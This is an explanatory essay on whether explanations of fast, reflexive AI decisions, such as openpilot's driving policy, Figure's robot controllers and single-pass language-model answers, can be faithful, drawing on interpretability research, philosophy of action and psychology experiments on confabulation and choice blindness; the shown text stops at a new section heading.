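# Can explanations of fast, reflexive AI decisions be faithful?

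## What is a fast decision, and what makes an explanation of it faithful?

Many AI systems act without a separate reasoning step, written or unwritten. A driving system turns camera images into steering many times a second, a robot controller turns joint positions into motor commands, and a language model answers "no" to a question without showing any working. In each case a neural network has learned to map inputs directly to outputs. People still ask why such a system acted as it did, especially when something has gone wrong, and engineers, companies and sometimes the system itself answer. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision. Whether fast decisions can be explained faithfully is a question for machine learning, and also for psychology and the philosophy of action, because people too act quickly and explain themselves afterwards.

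### Policies and where they come from

The object to be explained is a policy, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) defines as a function from the state of the world to an action, or to a distribution of actions from which the agent draws one. In practice, a machine receives only sensor data, so the input is an observation *o*, such as a few camera frames, and the action is *a* = π(*o*), where π is the policy. π is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. One run through the layers from input to output is called a forward pass. A fast decision is an action that a policy produces without any written or separately run step of reasoning. "Fast" refers to the missing step, though such decisions are usually quick too.

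Developers train the weights in two main ways. In imitation learning, they collect examples of what an expert did in different situations and adjust the weights until the network's outputs are close to the expert's. For driving, a common measure of closeness is the average distance between points on the predicted path and those on the path the human drove. Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The system acts, usually in simulation, a reward function returns a number, and training shifts the weights towards actions that bring more reward over time. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes driving agents that learned this way entirely from synthetic traffic, with copies of the policy driving among one another on simulated maps.

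Neither the distance nor the reward depends on what caused the policy's action. A policy that slows at a crossing gets the same score whether it slowed because of the pedestrian or because of the brake lights of the car in front.

When training ends, the developers freeze the policy. As Ashton and Franklin say, the agent then chooses actions without reflection. They describe this choice as a look-up, but a neural network contains no table of situations. Its forward pass computes intermediate quantities, some of which may correspond to things like "obstacle ahead", and the action may or may not depend on them. So even though the agent doesn't deliberate, an explanation can be right or wrong about what the network computed and whether the action depended on it.

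Planning may also have happened earlier. Some developers train a policy inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen next, so the looking ahead takes place during training. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the policy deployed in the car as a reactive agent that acts on current observations.

### Cars, robots and language models

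The best-documented example on public roads is openpilot, comma's open-source driver-assistance software, which steers the car and on some models also controls its speed. The notes for the 2026 release, *openpilot 0.11*, describe the driving policy as a small transformer (the type of network that also underlies language models) with two seconds of context. comma trained it to reproduce the actions that a far larger world model produced in simulated drives. The world model also received one second of future video, which the policy never gets in the car, so any foresight in the policy's behaviour comes from imitating the world model. The notes for a 2025 release, *openpilot 0.9.9*, give the driving model's rate in the car as 20 frames per second, which amounts to 72,000 fast decisions in an hour's drive.

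Some of these decisions may have been fatal. Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation of openpilot in September 2026, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured eleven. According to 凤凰网's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), the investigation covers about 30,000 devices and has reached no final conclusion. The same article points out that a device being powered on does not prove that openpilot was controlling the car. Investigators have to establish that the policy produced the action before they can ask why it did.

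Robot controllers run faster still. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot whose software has three layers. The middle layer is a network that turns camera images, touch and body position into target positions for every joint 200 times a second. Below it, a smaller network with 10 million parameters issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. The top layer is a slower network that interprets scenes and instructions, but it passes goals down as strings of numbers, not as readable sentences. The 10-million-parameter network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, in which an engineer could have traced a stumble to a particular line. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* presents the system's work at a car plant in Spartanburg as a first demonstration. The task is to pick unsorted parts out of containers and sort them into a trolley, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances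 the use of Physical AI in production*. This deployment is at an early stage, and openpilot has a longer public record.

A language model makes a fast decision when it answers a question or calls a tool, such as a program that deletes files, without writing any reasoning first. The model produces text in small pieces, with one forward pass for each piece, so a long answer takes many passes. But if the first piece is "yes", a single pass has largely settled the answer. Unlike the car and the robot, the model will reply in fluent sentences when asked why it made the decision.

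Developers could make all these systems reason in words before acting, and some do, but others avoid this step. The Chinese carmaker XPENG removed the language step from its driving system so that perception feeds directly into driving decisions, a change that CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen Becomes XPENG's First Customer for VLA 2.0 Intelligent Driving System* (2026) links to lower delay and better generalization. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that outscored two versions of Alpamayo, Nvidia's reasoning model for driving, in a simulator. Simulator results may not carry over to real roads, but this one gives little reason to expect fast policies to disappear. The robotaxi company Waymo combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) pairs a component for rapid reactions with a vision-language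 model for complex reasoning, and Waymo (2026) assigns real-time control to the rapid component.

### Convincing and true

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge acts on a reasoning process that never took place, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

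openpilot provides a milder example. Its display draws the lane lines on the road ahead, and a driver who watches the car keep neatly between them will naturally conclude that it steers by those lines. It doesn't. According to the *openpilot 0.11* notes, the software produces the lane lines for visualization only, and the driving policy makes no use of them. The policy may well respond to painted markings in the video in some form of its own. But if a fault wiped the drawn lines off the screen, the steering would stay the same, whereas a road crew that painted over the real ones might change it a good deal.

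Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness should not be judged by asking people which explanations look right, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. They also reject testing whether people perform better with the explanation than without it. In their example, a system highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

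We can separate faithful explanations from merely plausible ones by intervening, which means changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and observing whether the action changes. Suppose a driving policy stops at a red light behind another car that is also stopping. Most passengers would say it stopped for the light, but the footage fits equally well with the claim that it stopped because the car ahead did, or that it was already slowing down and continued. Policies that learn by imitation tend to repeat what they were just doing. Researchers call this the copycat problem, and KE:SAI name it as one of two key challenges in training driving policies. If we remove the lead car but leave the light red, and the policy now drives on, then the light alone did not make it stop.

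Long driving logs help somewhat, because they will include moments when the light is red and no car is ahead. Those moments amount to the same experiment run by chance, with less control over what else differs. Someone who knows how the system's parts connect can skip the experiment because they already know the result, as comma's engineers do with the drawn lane lines. Nobody knows the inside of a learned network that well.

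Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will differ from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to refute an explanation by finding one such input. They would rather know how faithful the explanation is, for which model and over which range of inputs.

### Predicting the action and naming its cause

An account is behaviourally faithful if someone who relies on it can predict what the system will do when conditions change. It is mechanistically faithful if it names the internal causes of the action. An account can be behaviourally faithful without being mechanistically faithful. For example, two sorting programs may return the same list for every input, although one swaps neighbouring items and the other splits the list and merges the halves. "It puts the items in order" perfectly predicts the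 output of both programs, but a description of the swapping is true of only one. Because the outputs always agree, we can find out which one only by inspecting or intervening on the programs' internal steps.

Much of the research on testing explanations relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption but don't defend it. The sorting programs are a counterexample, so a good behavioural record is evidence about the mechanism but not proof.

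Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make a similar distinction for models that write out reasoning before they drive. However, they use "behavioural" more narrowly, for what one can judge from observed reasoning and actions alone. In their example, a car changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If the tree is the real reason, the car should continue straight once the tree is gone. This tests the explanation by changing the conditions, and an explanation that passes is behaviourally faithful in the broader sense. To show that the written words about the tree caused the lane change, one would have to alter the words themselves.

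If a policy produces no text, researchers have to work with the network's internal activity. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from that activity, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the action may not depend on it. In activation steering, researchers add a pattern of numbers to the internal activity during a forward pass, such as the pattern that usually accompanies a pedestrian, and observe what changes. If the car then brakes on an empty road, they have evidence that the pattern can cause braking, although a large enough addition can also put a network into states that never occur in normal operation.

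People disagree about how much of a system's mechanism an explanation must describe. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether an automated decision was justified, provided it lets people track the system's behaviour. This is a good argument for the case he has in mind, where people want to challenge a decision about themselves, because people already explain official decisions to one another in these terms. Such an explanation is less useful to an engineer who must repair a policy that brakes too late, since two policies that have behaved the same way so far may need different repairs.

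### Four questions in one

Part of the disagreement about explanations comes from the word "why". Before version 0.11, openpilot's driving models did not reliably settle at a reasonable speed on the highway. Someone in such a car who asked "why did it do that?" could have wanted any of four things:

- Which inputs mattered? Perhaps a shadow on the road, perhaps nothing in the last two seconds of video. Attribution scores, which rate how much each input contributed to an output, are one attempt at an answer.
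- What was computed? The network may contain something like a target speed, or it may map images to acceleration with no such quantity in between.
- What was the action for? Going slowly might have served to keep a safe distance, or it might have served nothing.
- How did training produce the disposition? Here comma has an answer. Its older simulator could only simulate small deviations in speed, so it was difficult to show the model examples of slowing down or speeding up to a desirable one.

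The answer about training is a good explanation, and an intervention supports it. When comma switched to a learned simulator, the new model settled on a suitable speed more reliably. But someone could know all of this and still not know which part of the image mattered on a particular evening. An explanation can answer one of the four questions faithfully without answering the other three. Problems arise when people mistake a true answer to one question for an answer to another, as when a company describes what braking is for and the listener takes this as an account of what the network computed.

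The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose scheme Zerilli adopts, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His favourite example of the third was the chess computer, whose moves are far easier to predict if we assume that it wants to win. That assumption explains what a move was for and can predict the next one very well, but it doesn't explain how the computer calculates its moves.

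### A braking controller

We can keep the four questions apart by using a small example in which nothing is hidden. A car has a camera and a radar, and each either reports an obstacle ahead or does not. The controller brakes if at least one of them reports an obstacle, and otherwise does nothing. (Waymo's rapid component also combines camera and radar, along with laser sensing, but through a large learned network.) In our case, there is an obstacle in the road, both sensors report it, and the controller brakes.

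## Can an action have reasons that were never consulted?

Suppose a human driver is on the same road when a cyclist falls into her lane, and she swerves around him before she has time to think. Her passenger asks why, and she says, "To avoid the cyclist." Most of us would accept that answer. But she did not weigh the cyclist's safety against the risk of changing lanes, and if a true account of her reasons has to describe something that went through her mind, her answer is false.

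Philosophers of action disagree about whether an agent must consult a reason to act for it. An agent consults a reason if she represents it and weighs it before acting. Her behaviour is reason-responsive if it changes in the right way when the relevant facts change, whether or not she weighed them. The driver consulted no reasons, so the dispute is over whether responsiveness is enough for her to have acted for one.

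### Three senses of "reason"

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acted on. An explanatory reason helps explain the action, whether or not it favours the action or motivates anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the first two with a minister who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If she introduces the tax because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit, that is her motivating reason, but it doesn't justify the tax.

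In the driver's case, the normative reason is that a man is lying in the road. It is also her motivating reason, if she acted on it. If a near miss an hour earlier had put her on edge and quickened her reactions, that would be an explanatory reason only.

The three kinds of reason are easiest to tell apart when someone is mistaken. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. He has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes in it. Likewise, if the driver had swerved round a shadow that looked like a cyclist, she would have had no normative reason to swerve, but we could still say what she was responding to.

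People can also have a good reason, know that they have it, and act on a different one. Someone who vacuums early in the morning may know that she won't have time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but act on only one of these reasons. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. So even if the cyclist was a good reason to swerve and the driver saw him, he may not be the reason she swerved. She might already have been turning the wheel to miss a pothole.

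### The guidance condition

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes the best-known argument that acting for a reason requires more than a cause. On her view, a person acts for a reason only if they recognise some consideration as a reason and this recognition moves them to act. Philosophers call this the guidance condition.

Korsgaard supports it with an example that goes back to Thomas Nagel. A man has been conditioned to put a coin in whatever he believes is a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His desire and belief cause the action, but the action makes no sense. If we reconditioned him to put the coin in a drinks machine, he would do the correct thing, but Korsgaard would not call him any more rational, because he still wouldn't understand what the coin has to do with the drink.

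The condition also concerns responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Korsgaard thinks an action belongs to a person only if the person as a whole produced it. If some part of the person's psychology produced a movement by itself, the movement only resembles an action. On this view, a purely reflexive swerve is something that happened in the driver, and she had no reason for it.

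*Making Sense of Akrasia* quotes a passage in which Korsgaard allows that someone who has deeply internalized a principle may simply recognise that a case falls under it, without a chain of reasoning. The driver could therefore meet the condition if she instantly recognised the cyclist as someone she must not hit. It is hard to know whether she did that or merely detected an object in her path, and her confident answer afterwards would probably be the same either way.

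### The regress argument

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 against the stronger claim that acting for a reason always requires deliberating first. The same argument opens their book *In Praise of Desire*.

1. Deliberating is itself an action. As the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018) summarises the evidence, people can choose whether to do it, a boss can order it, and alcohol impairs it just as it impairs driving.
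2. People deliberate for reasons. Someone thinks over a job offer because a lot depends on it.
3. Suppose that nobody can act for a reason without first deliberating about whether to perform that action.
4. Then, before thinking over the job offer, she must deliberate about whether to think it over, and before that about whether to deliberate about it, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series before starting. So nobody could ever act for a reason, which is absurd, and the supposition is false.

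Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation begins from processes that are not themselves deliberate but still let us think and act for reasons. They say that once we accept that such processes exist, we should expect to find them everywhere. A person who walks into a dark room turns on the light in order to see, without deliberating.

A defender of deliberation could end the series with thinking that began for no reason, as thinking often does. But then every action we take for a reason would rest on thinking we had no reason to do, and it isn't obvious why that is better than an action that began for no reason. We also hold people answerable for whether they think. In an example from Atheist Ethicist, someone points a gun at another person and pulls the trigger without considering whether it is loaded, and much of the blame is for failing to consider this.

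Another defence is that the deliberation happened earlier. The driver may have decided as a learner always to keep clear of cyclists, and that decision supplies the reason for the swerve. This defence works for the swerve, but not for the first time she deliberated about anything, because she had no earlier decision to draw on.

The argument's obvious weakness is its target, the view that people act for reasons only when they have consciously deliberated. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, knows of nobody who holds this view. Korsgaard requires recognition, which need not be an action. For example, we recognise faces without deciding to.

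But the guidance condition has its own regress, as Peter Railton pointed out. If a desire can just happen to someone, so can the recognition of a reason. Conditioning might have given the man with the coin a sincere conviction that pencil sharpeners are a reason to insert coins. To exclude this, we would have to require that he recognise his conviction as well founded, then that he recognise that recognition as well founded, and so on. Korsgaard answers this regress by arguing that people follow some principles, such as taking the means to one's ends, simply by acting at all, so they need no further reason to follow them. If people have to recognise such a principle as a reason in order to be guided by it, the regress continues. If they don't, then a person can be guided without recognition, and Korsgaard has to explain why a driver couldn't be guided by a fallen cyclist in the same way.

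This second regress seems to me more damaging, because it applies to a view people actually hold. Arpaly and Schroeder's own version has been less well received. A reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents still have several defences. Even if their argument succeeds completely, it proves only that some actions have unconsulted reasons, and the swerve might not be one of those actions.

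### Between deliberation and mere causes

The traditional alternative to deliberative accounts is the desire-belief model, which says that people act for a reason when a desire and a belief that make sense of the action cause it in the right way. On this model, a driver can swerve because she wants to avoid hurting anyone and believes that swerving will prevent it, without thinking any of this through.

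Schlosser objects that people can be moved by a desire while seeing nothing good in what they do. An example adapted from Warren Quinn is a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios. He doesn't want to hear anything, and he sees no point in turning them on. He hardly seems to be acting for a reason. Schlosser therefore requires the agent to take something as a reason, which is less demanding than deliberating about it. In his example, Sue jumps into a river to save a drowning child. She has no time to weigh pros and cons, but she still acts on a consideration, roughly that the child will drown unless she does something.

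On this account, the driver's answer can be true even though she consulted no reasons. It is false if the cyclist merely caused her movement, as a subliminal cue might, without her taking him as a reason for it.

### Skilled action at speed

Hubert Dreyfus thought that even this much is missing in the best skilled performance. *Response to McDowell* (Dreyfus, 2007) describes an expert so absorbed in an activity that he responds directly to what the situation calls for, without attending to himself or to the objects around him. Dreyfus once heard a chess grandmaster say that, under extreme time pressure, he sometimes finds his arm making a move before he has taken in the position. Elsewhere Dreyfus describes skills as stored as dispositions to respond to situations rather than as representations in the mind.

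His opponent, John McDowell, agrees that skilled people do not stop to deliberate, but he thinks a rational adult's conceptual abilities are at work even in her unreflective actions. A woman and a dog may catch a frisbee with much the same movements, but the woman understands what she is doing as "catching this", so her catch falls within the scope of her rationality.

Dreyfus calls this a category mistake. We exercise our capacities on particular occasions, so someone can be able to give reasons without using that ability in everything she does. This is a fair objection to the inference, but McDowell could rely on the weaker claim that the woman's understanding affects what she does, so that she would pull back her hand if she saw that the object flying towards her was a saw blade.

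Dreyfus also distinguishes skilled action from reflex. He says that absorbed coping is a directed response that can succeed or fail, and that he takes responsibility for it because he can break it off. But he denies that a subject with reasons is present while it lasts. He borrows an example from Sartre, who runs after a streetcar with no thought of himself and only afterwards remembers an "I" who was trying to catch it. If Dreyfus is right, the driver who says "I swerved to avoid the cyclist" is likewise adding an "I" that was absent during the swerve.

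O'Connor, in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest*, objects that if absorbed actions lie outside the space of reasons, we can no longer ask whether people are acting for the wrong reasons. Yet we do criticise a driver who habitually passes cyclists more closely than she passes cars, even if she has never thought about it. Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, questions Dreyfus's evidence, asking how he can describe what absorbed coping is like if, as he sometimes suggests, it involves no experience at all.

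Barbara Montero doubts that experts stop thinking. In The Brains Blog's *How Fast Can You Think?*, she reports asking four strong chess players to think aloud during lightning games, in which each player has one minute for all their moves. The four talked almost without pause about moves and replies, though they had expected this to slow them down too much. They beat slightly weaker opponents, lost to slightly stronger ones, and felt that they had played at least as well as usual.

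Four players is a very small sample, and speaking may have produced some of the thoughts they reported, a possibility Montero raises herself. Even a forty-move lightning game also allows a player a second and a half per move, which is longer than many drivers have in an emergency. Montero accepts that simple trained movements, like hitting the chess clock, are automatic. A commenter argued that a driver who turns onto Elm Street on autopilot is still justified, because that is the way home. Montero, who takes acting on autopilot to mean acting without a reason, granted that the driver remains responsible but thought the driver might be unable to justify details like her speed.

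Others look for positions in between. Bergamin (2017) agrees with Montero that experts are not purely automatic, and argues that flow is spontaneous although it involves no concepts. In *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes*, Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues (2011) sketch a framework in which habits and skills differ along several dimensions. This seems sensible, since a chess move and a swerve may well need different answers.

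### When the answer is "for no reason"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which shaped much of this debate, identifies intentional actions as those to which a certain kind of "why?" question applies. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, and he works the pump to send water, which is poisoned, up to a house. These answers to "why?" set out the order in his action. Anscombe thought it absurd to treat such an order as a record of mental processes, because people rarely think through the steps. If she is right, a rationale can be true without reporting any thoughts.

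She also allowed "for no reason" as a proper answer to the question "why?", just as "none" is a proper answer when someone asks how much money is in your pocket. A driver who is drumming her fingers on the wheel can accept the question and answer that there is no reason. If a muscle spasm had jerked her arm, she would reject the question, because the movement wasn't intentional.

An action may have a reason at one level of detail but not at another. The driver swerved to avoid the cyclist, but she probably had no reason to turn the wheel thirty degrees rather than thirty-two. If so, an explanation that gave a reason for the exact angle would be false, even though the explanation of the swerve was true.

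### What would show that she responded to a reason

If a driver must consult a reason for it to be her reason, then her answer that she swerved "to avoid the cyclist" is false, and so is any other reason she could give. It would still be true that seeing him caused her to swerve. If responsiveness to the reason is enough, her answer can be true, and it is a testable claim about what her action depended on.

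Suppose researchers put her in a driving simulator and change one thing at a time. Without the cyclist, she should drive straight on. If a plastic bag blows across the same spot, she should swerve less or not at all. If a lorry is coming the other way, she should brake instead, because she now has a strong reason not to swerve. The colour of the cyclist's jersey should make no difference as long as she can see him. A driver who jerks the wheel for the bag and the cyclist alike, even into the path of the lorry, has a startle response that the cyclist triggered but that did not depend on the danger to him.

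The same kind of test distinguishes her from the man with the coin, who would go on feeding the pencil sharpener after learning that it contains no drinks. Korsgaard could still say that even a driver who passed every test would lack a reason unless she recognised it as one. More simulator runs could not settle the disagreement if both sides predicted the same results.

The driver's general disposition also may not explain what she did on one particular evening. She might reliably swerve for cyclists in the simulator but have been steering round a pothole this time. To find out, we would want to know where she was looking and whether the wheel moved before the cyclist fell. Her own testimony is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can be sincerely wrong about why they acted.

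Dreyfus cited actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one component chooses actions and another predicts how well they will turn out, as a model of human skill. Engineers train artificial policies with the same method and can test them by varying the road just as freely. But passing these tests is enough for a policy to have acted for a reason only if it would be enough for the driver too.

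## How accurately do people explain their own fast actions?

Catching a ball is a better test of how accurately people explain fast actions than swerving a car, because psychologists have a good theory of the rule that catchers follow and can compare it with what catchers say. Nobody knows exactly what a driver's brain computed when she swerved, so her explanation is hard to check. A catcher sees the ball and runs within a second or two, without reasoning about it, much as a driving policy turns camera images into steering.

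### Catching a ball

Suppose someone throws a ball straight towards you, and you have to run forwards, run backwards or stand still to catch it. As you watch the ball, your line of sight makes an angle α with the horizontal. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, describe how this angle changes. If the ball is going to land in front of you, α rises and then falls. If the ball is going over your head, α rises faster and faster. If the ball is going to hit you in the eye, α keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

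It may seem odd that your gaze keeps rising while the ball is coming down. To see why it does, ignore air resistance and suppose that the ball starts at your eye level, moves towards you at a horizontal speed *v* and arrives after a time *T*. At time *t*, its height above your eye is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its distance from you is *v*(*T* − *t*). Dividing the height by the distance gives

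tan α = *gt* / 2*v*

The ball loses height towards the end, but it also gets closer, and the factor (*T* − *t*) cancels. So tan α grows at a constant rate, which means α rises at a decreasing rate.

Catchers run in a way that produces this pattern. If a catcher is running forwards and his gaze starts to drop, he speeds up. If his gaze starts to rise faster and faster, he slows down. He never has to predict where the ball will land, because following this rule brings him there at the same time as the ball. According to Reed and colleagues, this theory explains 99% of the variance in the data, and there is no competing theory for balls that come straight at the catcher.

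People know whether they are looking up or down, so they could in principle report what they do. In their first experiment, Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who all considered themselves above average at ball games to imagine catching a ball from 20 metres away and explain how they would know which way to move. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze. He tried to work out the answer from first principles and was wrong about how catchers use the angle. Some of the others credited "experience" but couldn't say what experience had taught them.

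The rest said they knew they were in the right place if the ball peaked halfway between them and the thrower. This can't be how they do it, because fielders start running the right way before the ball peaks. A spectator watching from the side could see the peak, but fielders can't tell when it happens, because their gaze keeps rising smoothly.

In the second experiment, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. Judges scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.28 for a ball caught at eye level and up to 0.98 for the others. The students were about equally confident about all five, and skilled players did no better than people who rarely played. They may have been right about the other throws for the wrong reason, because someone who assumes that her eyes go up and down with the ball will be right about a ball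 that lands short but wrong about one caught at eye level.

In the third experiment, nine students caught real balls while thinking about their gaze, then chose which of seven descriptions matched what had just happened. They scored 0.53 on eye-level catches, against 0.44 when they had only imagined them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the catch nearest to eye level, one of the nine students chose the right description. Six said that their gaze rose and then stayed constant, which is nearly right, since the rise does slow down. The other two said that it dropped sharply at the last moment, although on film it kept rising. Nine people is a small sample, but these two errors are harder to dismiss than the six near misses, because a catcher who ran so as to make his gaze drop would miss the ball.

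All these people could truthfully have said that they were running to catch the ball. They knew the purpose of the action, but not which input mattered or what their brains computed from it.

A catcher can follow the rule without storing it as a sentence. Reed and colleagues describe earlier work in which McLeod and Maass had a neural network control a runner's acceleration, using the changing angle of gaze as input. In each round, they kept the versions that got closest to the ball and recombined them. After about 50 rounds, the network made the runner move so that the angle of gaze rose at a decreasing rate. Reed and colleagues think that catchers also hold the rule in the strengths of connections between neurons, and that they can't report it because reporting requires concepts.

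### Stockings and detergents

Few people say "I don't know" when someone asks why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

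Another of their experiments comes closer to a fast decision. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Those who had learned this pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the share of intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some of them were probably right, because if 10% would have given the intended answer anyway, then about half of those who gave it didn't need the cue. The experiment can't show which students these were.

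Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by naming the cause that seems most plausible given their general theories about what causes what, rather than by remembering how they decided. One such theory is that people choose stockings for their knit or sheerness. These explanations are true only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea by asking women to judge a job applicant from her file. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They then compared how much each fact changed the women's judgements with how much the women said it had. The correlation between reported and real effects was 0.94 for judgements of the applicant's intelligence, −0.31 for how much the women liked her, and close to zero for how sympathetic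 and flexible they thought she was. Other women, who guessed how such facts would affect them without seeing the file, were just as accurate as the first group on each judgement, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Critics later objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the same data found evidence that the women who read the file had some access to their own thinking.

Comparing people's explanations with those of outsiders is a good idea even if the critics are right about the data. Nisbett and Wilson argue that a correct report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than what observers could say from a general description of the situation. A stricter test also gives the observers the person's whole record of behaviour. If she can still report something about herself that they could not work out, she has what philosophers call privileged access.

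Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses in the studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position only to avoid looking silly, and others may have been right that something else mattered more.

### What the shoppers may have meant

Psychologists call made-up explanations of this kind confabulation. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) prefers to define confabulation as sincerely offering an explanation that is not based on the relevant evidence. People who confabulate believe their explanations, so they are not lying, and the explanations may be true by accident.

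But the shoppers may not all have been confabulating. Bortolotti imagines three people who each choose the rightmost pair of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it for that reason, but she was wrong that it was brighter, perhaps because its position made it look that way. Roberto chose it because of its position and came up with the explanation about brightness afterwards. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she takes "why?" as a request to justify her choice, so she gives a good reason for choosing stockings without claiming that it influenced her.

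Only Roberto is confabulating. Sylvia, like Othello, is mistaken about the facts but correct about her reason. Her explanation is also compatible with the researchers' finding, because position could have determined what she did even if brightness was her reason for doing it.

Bortolotti thinks that most of the shoppers were like Roberto. This is plausible, but the sales-counter data fit all three. Researchers could find out more by asking new shoppers to rate the brightness of each pair without choosing any. If they rated the rightmost pair brighter, there would be more reason to believe Sylvia.

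### Swapped faces

The stocking data show a pattern across a group, but they can't prove that any particular shopper was wrong about her reasons. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test individuals. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected instead.

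People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. The others explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those features can't have produced the choice. Others praised a smile while looking at a solemn face, so at least part of their original reason had survived. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

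Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people see the swap and keep quiet. They ran a version of the experiment on a computer with colour photographs and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The 41 participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, they looked through all the pairs again and picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment.

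The results were weaker with black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment. A second group of 23 people could pick out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, although their pupils still widened. Pupils might respond to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of, so the widening doesn't prove that people noticed the swaps. Grassi and colleagues consider such an unconscious response unlikely, but they accept that their findings may not fully apply to sleight of hand, where there is no key to press by mistake. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed that people were not simply afraid to speak up.

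If many people notice the swap, they know their own choices better than the 2005 results suggest, but this doesn't make their explanations more faithful. Of the ten people in the first computer experiment who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. They were playing along, and a listener could not have told this apart from confabulation.

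Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, studied when people accept a false account of what they chose. Thirty people looked at overlaid images of a face and a spiral and chose which one to concentrate on while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A computer inferred each choice from the recording and displayed it, but on a quarter of trials it displayed the opposite. The participants then reported what they had chosen. Confident reports were correct more often than hesitant ones after true feedback (80% against 58%), but less often after false feedback (46% against 66%). Confident false reports were most common when the brain signal of the original choice had been weak and erratic.

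In this experiment, the computer identified the choice correctly only about 78% of the time during its training. Whenever it was wrong, the "false" feedback was actually true, and the researchers would have wrongly counted someone who confidently agreed with it as confabulating. Rebouillat and colleagues checked practice trials and found that the signal was no weaker when the computer was wrong, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. They also tested only whether people knew what they had chosen, and knowing why is presumably harder.

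People seem to use their own movements as evidence too. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people very confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action.

### Choosing a home

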